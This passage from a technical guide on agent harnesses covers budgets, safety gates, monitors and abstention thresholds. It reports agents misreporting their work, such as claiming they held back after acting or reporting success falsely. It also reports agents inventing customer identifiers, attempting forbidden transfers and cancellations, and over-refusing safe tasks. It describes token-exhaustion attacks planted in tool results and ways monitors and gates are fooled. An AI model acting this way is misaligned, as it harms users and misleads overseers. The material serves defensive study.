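Larger jobs consist of several tasks, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call nodes. Suppose one node collects data, a second analyses it and a third writes a report, with up to four attempts each. That allows 12 attempts. If the report fails because the data are incomplete, the harness can send the job back to the first node and renew the attempts. With at most `R` of these repair rounds, the limit is:

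`total attempts ≤ (1 + R) × sum of the attempts allowed per node`

If `R` is 2, the job makes one normal pass and up to two repair passes. Each pass has 12 attempts, so an operator can work out before the job starts that it will make at most 36. If each attempt takes at most ten steps of the size assumed earlier, 36 attempts use up to about 5 million input tokens, which would cost about $25 without caching.

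The repair limit `R` has to apply to the whole job. If each node had its own limit that reset after every repair, two nodes could send work back to each other forever. The harness also counts repair rounds from its log, because a count kept only in memory would reset after a crash. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard in a test, the run never ended.

### Budgets under attack

An attacker can make an agent use too many tokens by planting text in the documents or web pages that its tools return. Chen and colleagues built a harness to contain such attacks. It divides a task into subtasks in advance and gives each one a single token allowance. The agent can't renew the allowance by retrying, restarting or changing its plan.

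A subtask's allowance has to exceed what it normally uses, because the harness reserves the most tokens each call could use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, 36,000 in total. It has used 22,000 before the third call. That call has a prompt of 13,000 tokens and may produce up to 16,000 more, so the harness must reserve 29,000 for it, and the subtask needs an allowance of 51,000. Chen and colleagues calculate the required allowance for normal runs, take a high percentile and add a margin.

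Their experiments also used these fixed limits for each run.

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model calls | 100 |
| Steps | 100 |
| Tool calls | 400, of up to 120 seconds each |
| Total time | 35 minutes |
| Recovery attempts after an interruption | 3, which share 10% of the run's tokens |

These are one team's settings, not an industry standard. The team chose the total token limit separately for each model and type of task.

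Chen and colleagues compared their harness with one that had the same subtasks, step limit and deadline but no token allowances. They used 127 tasks, most of them in customer service. When there was no attack, the allowances did little harm. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, each harness completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate was 86% with allowances and 83% without.

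The next table shows the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without allowances | Tokens with allowances | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long misleading messages that stay in the transcript | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

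The allowances saved the most tokens when a tool returned one huge result, which the other harness kept resending. They saved few tokens with false timeouts, because each timeout adds only a short message. With the misleading messages, they cut token use by 22.5%, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%.

In a recovery attempt, the harness rebuilds the transcript from verified facts and leaves out suspect content. These attempts raised the success rate, averaged over all intensities, from 21–31% to 55–64%, depending on the attack. If a harness enforces a hard token limit and has no way to resume, an attacker who can't run up the bill can still stop the agent from finishing its work.

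### How many steps deployed agents take

Few companies in 2025 let an agent run for close to 100 steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) analyses survey answers from people who build agents, covering systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

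In interviews, developers said they set these limits deliberately because the problems are difficult, the agent's plans are unpredictable and responses need to be quick. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each task.

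If a person steps in after ten steps, the run will have used at most 140,000 input tokens at the token counts assumed earlier. The person can also correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

The survey ran from July to October 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Deployed agents may well work for longer stretches now.

### What a budget cannot do

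Mrs Hale's run would have stayed within any sensible budget. It used three model calls and 6,250 input tokens, but its answer to Dr Lee was that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe. An agent that invents a tool result can use less of its budget than one that calls the tool. Operators should therefore review runs that are unusually short for their task as well as the most expensive ones.

If the harness asks the model for its best answer so far when the budget runs out, the model may write a confident reply from unfinished research, and the user can't tell that nobody checked it. Frameworks don't always help with this. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK on what happens when an agent exceeds its step limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

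Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness gives a run stopped by a limit the status "halt". It uses "done" only for results that passed a check, though a faulty check can still pass bad work. An application that shows users the partial result of a halted run should label it as incomplete and unchecked.

The status of a stopped run doesn't show why the agent failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the same tasks to agents from four providers. Three finished each task at the first attempt, while the fourth used up every attempt on every task. The team almost published this as a weakness of the fourth agent, but the cause was their own setup. They hadn't given the agent permission to write files. It also used a different folder as its workspace, so when it did create a file, the check couldn't find it, even though the agent reported success. The limit worked correctly each time, and the team found the mistake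 only by looking more closely at the agent's output.

A limit can also stop a run between two actions that belong together. If the scheduling agent cancels an appointment and runs out of budget before it books a new one, the patient has no appointment. The harness should make sure that enough budget remains to complete the booking before it allows the cancellation. If a run stops during a booking call, the booking may have gone through even though no confirmation arrived. Chen and colleagues' harness looks up the actual state of the booking before it allows a retry, since repeating a successful call could book the patient twice.

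## How is a system made to refuse when a check fails?

A budget stops a run that has used too much, but a run within its budget can still cancel the wrong booking. To prevent that, the harness needs a gate, a check that an action or answer must pass before the harness executes or returns it. The harness also needs a rule for what to do when the gate can't determine whether the action or answer passes.

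The usual starting point is fail-safe defaults, one of the design principles for computer security that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the rule as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system should therefore deny access unless something shows that it is allowed.

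A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones when somebody forgets an entry. If an airline leaves an action off its agent's permitted list, the agent refuses a legitimate request and a customer soon complains, but if the airline leaves one off a forbidden list, the agent carries it out and perhaps nobody notices. A second principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, so a gate that covers only some routes to the booking system doesn't satisfy it.

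Refusing isn't always the safe choice. For example, a car is unsafe if it ignores the brake pedal because a security check has crashed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that designers have read the principle too simply as "deny access", which may not be enough for cars, planes and connected devices.

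*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, has two policies. Ordinary actions fail closed, meaning they are rejected if a field is missing, the mission has expired or the checker crashes. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for human help, can be approved in advance so that the robot can still stop when the gate or the network is down. For a support agent, the equivalent would be passing the customer to a person.

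### Rejection, breakdown and missing evidence

A harness that fails closed blocks the action whether the check rejects it, breaks down or lacks evidence, but the next step differs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a file that a gate can't read. If the agent wrote the file, the gate should reject it and report what is wrong so that the agent can try again. If the file holds the gate's own reference data, the run should stop, because the agent isn't allowed to change the file and another attempt would be pointless. The error message may be identical in both cases. Their harness distinguishes the cases by who was responsible for the file, using a list of files the agent may not touch that was written before the run.

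Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checks reported a breakdown whenever the agent produced an empty or malformed file. The harness then ended the run, even though it had the information the agent needed to fix the file.

Treating a breakdown as approval is worse. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found this in an optional security check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The check uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. If the reply is empty, the code can't parse it or the request fails, the check returns "allow". Two later guards do fail closed when a checker crashes, but these failures don't trigger them because the first check has already turned the crash into an ordinary approval.

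Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket. The harness could proceed as follows:

1. It holds the cancellation, and every other action the model requested in the same reply, while it runs the check.
2. If the check passes, it carries out the cancellation and confirms the result in the booking system.
3. If the check rejects the cancellation, it gives the model the reason and allows a fixed number of new attempts. If none passes, the customer is told which rule applies: "This fare can't be cancelled more than 24 hours after booking."
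4. If the check crashes or times out, it repeats the check once without asking the model to change anything, since the request may be fine. If the check fails again, it alerts an operator and tells the customer: "We couldn't check your booking, so we haven't cancelled it. A colleague will contact you."
5. If evidence is missing, it tries to get it from whoever has it. It asks the customer for a missing booking number, or looks up an uncertain fare once. If that doesn't work, it hands the case to a person, with a note of what is missing, and tells the customer so.
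6. If the run stops after some actions have gone through, it looks up which ones took effect and reverses those it can, starting with the latest. It then tells the customer what has changed and what a person still has to put right.

The responses in step 5 come from *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The paper adds a third response for missing approval, in which the agent prepares the action, states exactly what it will change and waits for the user to agree. It also recommends that the harness log every pause, because a justified pause looks the same as a crash from outside.

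*Stop Means Stop* (2026) supports the caution in step 1. It found that in five of the six agent frameworks it tested, a rejection didn't reliably stop other actions running in parallel. For example, a supervisor could reject a cancellation, and the refund requested alongside it could still go out.

Step 6 often can't restore everything. An airline may be able to rebook a cancelled seat if nobody has taken it, but it can't unsend an email. A harness should therefore delay irreversible steps until the other checks have passed.

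### Why the gate belongs in the harness

A gate in the harness runs before every tool call, whatever the prompt contains. The operator can make it stricter for riskier tools without changing the model. If a developer puts the cancellation rules in the prompt instead, the customer's messages or tool results, which are also in the prompt, might convince the model that the rules don't apply.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two approaches on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 of them, the agent was supposed to pause because it lacked a required detail, a way to confirm something or the user's approval. The other 24 supplied the missing item, so the agent was supposed to go ahead.

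| Model | Hazardous tasks blocked: rule in prompt | Hazardous tasks blocked: gate in harness | Safe tasks completed: rule in prompt | Safe tasks completed: gate in harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 90.0% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.5% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 90.8% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 90.0% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
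| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

With no rule, GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks (79.2%). With the rule in its prompt, it completed only one, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The gate blocked more hazardous tasks than the prompt did for every model, and every model except Llama also completed more safe tasks with the gate.

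These results support putting the gate in the harness, but the exact figures are less reliable. A different outcome on one safe task would change the result by about four percentage points. The 144 tasks are variations on 24 hand-written ones, and the researchers built both the tasks and the gate around the same three kinds of missing information.

Their gate used ordinary code to check for missing fields, but it relied on a separate copy of GPT-4o to judge whether the user had approved an action. A model used in this way can make mistakes or be deceived. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that it is still safe to add one to a gate made of ordinary code, provided that an action must pass both:

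`false-accept rate (code and model) ≤ false-accept rate (code alone)`

The false-accept rate is the share of bad actions that get through. If an action must pass both a code check and a model check, adding the model can't raise this rate, because any bad action that gets through has also passed the code. The only errors the model can add are wrong refusals. If passing either check were enough, the model could add false accepts but not wrong refusals, and anyone who could fool the model could get past the code.

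A gate on tool calls can miss what an agent's scripts do, such as deleting a file that the agent isn't allowed to delete directly. *ActPlane* (2026) tested gates that look for forbidden patterns in tool calls, a method that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex support. These gates led to the right outcome in only 45.3% of 190 cases. ActPlane enforces its rules in the operating system instead, and it did better mostly in cases where the agent acted indirectly. A gate on tool calls works best when the agent has a short list of specific tools, as an airline agent does.

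### Four gates for an airline agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) gives the most detailed test of such gates. It uses the airline tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, changes database records and has to follow a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state.

The booking tools accept any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. The policy document includes two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures involved no tool error, and nothing in the run indicated that the database was wrong.

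Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a short piece of ordinary code:

`gate(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject`

A gate reads the database but can't change it, and it doesn't call a model. If the gate rejects a request, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason instead of a result.

The agent ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without them. The gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five runs rising from 8% to 26%. In a replication with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

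A gate that only blocks actions can raise the success rate because many tau2-bench tasks require the agent to refuse, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 runs because the cancellation gate relies on the database instead of the customer's claims. Each setup without gates solved it in at most one of 16 runs.

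Most of the gain came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The gates were very uneven, however. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoided the blocked request.

| Gate | What it is meant to block | Blocks | Correct blocks |
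|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flight rules forbid | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Wrong baggage charges and forbidden removal of bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |

The cancellation gate provided nearly all of the benefit. The baggage gate blocked 20 legitimate requests for every forbidden one, even though it was also ordinary, deterministic code. A team that adds a gate should check a sample of the requests it blocks by hand before relying on it.

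Correctly blocking an action doesn't guarantee a good outcome. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

With the stronger model GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% when gates were added. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they didn't replicate it, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Gates made three tasks worse. Gates blocked something in 43 of 250 runs, so the model was still attempting forbidden changes. Stronger models may attempt fewer forbidden actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used a model as judge to look for policy violations in tau2-bench runs without a guard. The judge flagged about 15% of runs by the two smallest models and 5 to 8% of runs by three larger ones.

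Gates don't help where the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks with such tools, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be chance. Most of the apparent loss came from a bug that made a gate block corrected requests.

The airline result may not carry over to other tasks, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates with the 50 test tasks in view and the replication reused those tasks. They also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked equally well. In a separate test on tau2-bench, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions improved compliance and preserved the success rate, a more modest benefit than in the airline result.

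The four gates fail open if they crash, and the harness only records the error. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block legitimate requests. That is reasonable in an experiment on whether correct gates help, because a crash leaves the agent no worse off than it was without gates. At an airline, however, a crash in the cancellation gate would allow the cancellations it exists to prevent, and the customer would receive an ordinary confirmation. Eight scripts in Wu's personal assistant lost their validation this way.

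### Gates that pass when there is nothing to check

A gate can also run normally and still approve bad work. In a task from Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, since both totals would then be zero and no uncategorised transactions would remain. The prompt told the agent not to delete anything, but no code checked whether it had.

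A gate that passes because there was nothing to check is called vacuous, a term from formal verification. Reviewers tend to miss the fault because every condition in the gate is correct. The gate lacks a condition requiring that there be something to check.

One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using a pattern built from a list of known reporters, the series of volumes in which courts' decisions appear, then checked each match against the same list. It passed a document containing the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100". The reporter wasn't on the list, so the search found no citations, and the gate treated the empty result as a pass. Invented cases are especially likely to name a reporter that isn't on the list, so the gate was especially likely to miss them.

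To look for such faults, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work that a gate had accepted. Some of the damage was mechanical, such as emptying a file. For the rest, they asked AI agents that hadn't been shown the gate to meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. They found 47 faults in gates that had already passed review and shipped. In 34 of these, the gate accepted bad work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In 11, it reported bad work as a breakdown of the check, and in two it rejected good work. The paper sometimes calls these 47 faulty gates, but the total includes failed repairs, so there may be fewer separate gates.

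After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged outputs, but the same tests had guided the repairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept an output's structure and removed its content. For example, a contract kept all its headings but lost the text beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such outputs (23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.4 to 35.4%).

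The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of the accepted outputs turned out to be fine. For example, one task was to remove fixed waiting times from some software tests, and emptying the tests removed those waiting times.

Three of the 14 failures came from a fault the team had already repaired in another gate, which had accepted an operations manual with headings and no text. Nobody had applied the repair to the gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements. The old tests couldn't expose the fault because they removed the headings as well as the text. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the gates pass a particular set of tests, and a new type of test is more useful than extra examples of the old type.

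A developer can fix a vacuous gate by also requiring that the work is present and, where possible, that none of it has disappeared. The accounts gate now has a list of the original transactions and rejects any result that is missing one of them. This also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward entries.

A gate can fail in a similar way if it relies on the object it is checking to report the result. In the same harness, a gate had to give a reason whenever it passed something. The code relied on the reason object to report whether it was empty, so a specially written object could falsely report that it wasn't. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed this by having the harness measure the text itself. Similarly, an agent's message that a customer has approved a refund is no substitute for the customer's own message.

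### Why blocking 94% of unsafe actions left few safe successes

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than the airline result suggests. In one study, blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The review attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes after a check blocked the first. It gives the finding its lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it.

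The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used two fairly small open models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A verifier, which was the same model as the agent but with different instructions, checked each action before it ran and could send it back up to three times. Sah and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent broke a rule at any point, even if the database ended in the right state.

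| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The share of safe and correct runs was already between 0 and 2.6% when nothing was blocked, so the verifier didn't cause the low figures. It didn't improve them much either, and the setup with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Agents looking for a way around a block can't be the main explanation, since they broke the rules just as often when nothing was blocked.

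Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one retail run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the agent completed the task in an account the customer had never identified. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

The verifier would probably have approved the search for John Doe, because it had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. The agent needs those tools to verify anyone. Invented identifiers turned up in nearly every run, so the 94% figure, which is for the same model on the same retail tasks, must leave out most of them.

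The verifier also failed open, since the harness accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections. This happened in only 28 runs, and when Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if those runs had stopped, the success rate changed by at most 0.3 points.

The two studies differ mainly in what their checks had to do. Reddy and colleagues' best gate compared a cancellation with facts in the database, which ordinary code can do reliably. Sah and colleagues relied on a model to detect violations, and the most common violation depended on where information had come from. Sah and colleagues also used a stricter measure of success. Reddy and colleagues looked only at the final database, so a run in which the agent invented an identifier could still count as a success.

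The verifier in *The Verifier Tax* could work much like the cancellation gate when it had a fact to compare. In one airline run, a customer demanded a full refund and claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed. The verifier blocked the refund, the agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a person, and the run counted as a success on the benchmark.

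Sah and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, a gate for invented identifiers, in which ordinary code would reject any identifier that hadn't already appeared in the run. The code would also need to accept details from the customer's own messages, because legitimate searches use them. With that addition, the gate would have stopped the search for John Doe, but it wouldn't stop a customer who supplied someone else's name and postcode.

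## When should a system withhold an answer or hand over to a person?

A gate can check a cancellation against the booking record and get a definite result. Most answers can't be checked against such a record, so a detector can at best estimate how likely they are to be wrong. The harness then needs a cut-off for that estimate, above which it withholds the answer. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much harm withholding the answer would do.

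### The release rule

Call the chance of error `p`, the loss from a released error `L` and the cost of withholding `C`. `C` includes the time of whoever takes over the case and any harm from the delay. If the system releases the answer, the average loss is `p × L`. If it withholds the answer, it pays `C` whether the answer was right or wrong. Releasing is therefore cheaper when:

`p × L < C`, which is the same as `p < C / L`

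Suppose it costs $20 to pass a case to a person. If a wrong answer costs $10,000, the system should release an answer only if the chance that it is wrong is below 0.2%. If a wrong answer costs $50, that threshold rises to 40%, so even a doubtful answer can be worth releasing.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) notes that statisticians have long studied this choice as classification with a reject option. In a later approach, called learning to defer, researchers train a model together with a rule for passing cases to an expert.

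Few detectors can guarantee an error rate of 0.2%. The hypothetical detector in the section on retrieved documents caught 80% of hallucinations, but 0.65% of the answers it didn't flag were still wrong. To reach 0.2% at the same false-alarm rate, it would have to catch about 94%. The operator would also need evidence that the rate is that low. Checking about 1,500 released answers and finding no errors would give 95% confidence that it is below 0.2%, but the operator would have to start again after changing the model or prompt.

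Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that combined fixed rules with a language model to score the risk of 125 actions a coding agent might propose. To block every dangerous action, the guard had to block nearly all the safe ones too. Turan chose hard cases, such as disguised delete commands, so a guard should do better on ordinary work.

When the threshold is this low, either a person has to review every case or ordinary code has to check each one against known facts. In Mrs Hale's case, the harness could have blocked "No interactions found" unless it had sent the checker every medicine on her list, which it could verify without estimating `p`.

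### Sorting tasks

A team can sort its tasks even though nobody can measure the harm of a clinical error exactly. The error's severity and reversibility determine `L`, while time pressure and the quality of the fallback determine `C`. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses only reversibility and impact to sort actions into those the harness always blocks, those it always allows and those it sends to a person. Adding time pressure and fallback quality matters most when a delay is dangerous.

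| | Medication order | Payment to a new recipient | Urgent triage question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible result of an error | Serious injury | Loss of the whole sum | A patient with a heart attack stays at home |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Only before the patient takes the drug | Often not | No |
| Harm from waiting an hour | Usually small | Usually small | Possibly fatal |
| Fallback | A doctor or pharmacist | The account holder | Emergency services |
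| Reasonable design | Code checks every order and a person signs it | Hold the payment until the account holder confirms the recipient | Give fixed emergency advice at once and alert a nurse |

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment like those in the table, in which a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses, and one agent assumes the first is the main one and sends everything there. Asking the user would take a minute, and nobody can reverse a Bitcoin transfer, so the agent should ask even if it is 95% sure.

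Withholding is much less safe in triage. Suppose a patient writes about chest pain at two in the morning, and the system holds its answer until a nurse starts work at eight. `C` could then be as large as `L`, and the rule would let the system release very unreliable answers. The clinic needs a third option, such as a prewritten message telling the patient to call an ambulance, which the harness can send without relying on the model.

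Some wrong answers to a triage question also do more harm than others. A needless ambulance does far less harm than a missed heart attack, so a system can reasonably advise calling an ambulance at a much higher chance of error than it can advise waiting until Monday. A single threshold for all triage answers would not account for this difference.

### Error against coverage

If a detector ranks answers by how suspicious they are, the operator can choose how many to withhold. Coverage is the share of answers the system still gives. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the operator withholds the most suspicious first.

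| Answers, most suspicious first | Wrong | Chance of error in this group | Coverage after withholding this group too | Error rate among the answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 120 | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| 201–400 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 401–600 | 20 | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 601–1,000 | 20 | 5% | 0% | None given |

The last two columns are points on a curve of error against coverage. With a threshold of 40%, the system should withhold only the first 200 answers. With a threshold of 0.2%, it should withhold all of them, since even the least suspicious group is wrong 5% of the time. The operator should compare the threshold with the chance of error in each group, because the average among released answers can look acceptable while one group is far too risky.

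A detector that withheld answers at random would leave the error rate at 20% at any coverage, so its curve would be flat. It would still reduce the number of wrong answers that reach users. If it withheld 500 of the 1,000 answers, about 100 of the 200 wrong ones would go with them, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that its monitor had halved the number of wrong answers. A monitor therefore has to beat random abstention at the same coverage, which gives:

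`wrong answers expected = wrong answers without the monitor × coverage`

Gurram made this comparison for a simple monitor of tool-using agents. The monitor abstained after a second failed or malformed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, it abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks and cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have cut it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from how the monitor chose tasks to abstain on.

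The rule about failed tool calls accounted for that advantage. On tasks where it made the monitor abstain, the agent without the monitor had failed 85% of the time. For the rule about unexplained numbers, the figure was 24%, worse than picking tasks at random, because it had flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. But even the rule about failed tool calls mostly made up for a fault in the harness, which hadn't given the model each tool's parameters. When Gurram supplied them, malformed calls largely disappeared and the rule rarely triggered.

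Those results relied on the word-matching score that had counted so many invented answers as correct. Gurram's stricter validator could score 475 of the tasks, and the monitor had abstained on 186 of these. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of the 186 wrongly, while abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Variation between runs may explain part of the shortfall, but the monitor did no better than chance. It also reduced the number of tasks the agent got right from 144 to 41.

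### Do models stop by themselves?

A model might detect a bad situation that a simple monitor misses. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. One version of the prompt didn't mention quitting, another allowed it, and a third listed situations in which the agent must quit, such as when it couldn't rule out harm. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

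Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but models differed widely.

| Model | Tasks quit, with instructions | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
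| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

In the Bitcoin example, the agent that only had permission to quit noticed the two addresses but sent the money anyway, while the agent with explicit instructions stopped and asked.

The safety gains need to be checked against the same control as Gurram's monitor. An agent that quits a task before acting takes no risky action, so it should get the top safety score. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit 72% of tasks at random before acting and scored as usual on the rest, its average safety score would have been about 2.4, higher than the 2.2 it achieved. Its steady helpfulness score is better evidence that it chose sensibly which tasks to quit. The study also barely tests needless quitting, because every instruction leaves out something important.

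*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act when they should and stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. For example, an agent has to summarise the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where it should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the register of approved documents lists 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the unchanged task and declines or asks a question in the changed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

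The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but stopped correctly in only 59.1% of the others. They needlessly refused at most 19.4% of the tasks they should have completed, since that figure also includes other failures. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high overall as Gemini 3.1 Pro but was more cautious, stopping correctly 79.0% of the time and completing 76.5% of the tasks it should have completed. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% but stopped correctly in only 43.6% of the others. Newer models may do better on both.

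The stakes also made little difference to how often the models declined. When they should have stopped, they declined 63.0% of tasks that would change something, such as a booking, and 62.0% of tasks that only asked for information. The operator therefore can't rely on the model to apply a lower threshold to a payment than to a summary, and has to build the value of `L` into the harness.

In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped), the agent took the forbidden action or gave the forbidden answer, then reported that it had held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before they identified a contradiction in the rebooking instructions. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds. In runs where the reason to stop emerged partway through, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received that reason in a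 tool result.

An easy way to stop can keep an agent from using up its budget on a task it cannot complete. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight configurations of leading models on coding tasks that a hidden obstacle made impossible, such as a file the agent had no permission to edit. When the agent had a tool for passing the task to a person, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The study also found that an agent can stop at the right moment and still write a poor handover.

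### The case for informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents carry on when they shouldn't because their developers reward it. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, and many benchmarks give credit only for finished tasks. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. Some tests of web agents gave a zero both to an agent that declined a task and to one that leaked a credit card number. Companies then track completion rates, which make every question to the user look like a failure.

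One proposal is informed abstention, in which the harness pauses when a specific precondition is missing, blocks only the next action and states what would allow the task to continue. Suppose a manager tells a personnel agent to "give Sarah a $500 bonus", but the company employs two Sarahs and the payment tool requires a reason. The agent should ask which Sarah the manager means and what the bonus is for. A vague reply such as "I can't do that safely" wouldn't tell the manager what information is missing.

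This approach suits tasks with a very low threshold because it often doesn't require estimating `p`. Code can establish that the reason is missing, but it can't catch an error when every precondition appears to be met. The request to check Mrs Hale's medicines was complete and the checker reported success, so the harness would not have paused.

The tests described in the previous section also show that, without any safety rule, models can err in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B completed 91.7% of safe tasks but blocked 50.8% of hazardous ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 29.2% of safe tasks and blocked 61.7% of hazardous ones. A test with only hazardous tasks would have favored Claude without revealing its excessive caution.

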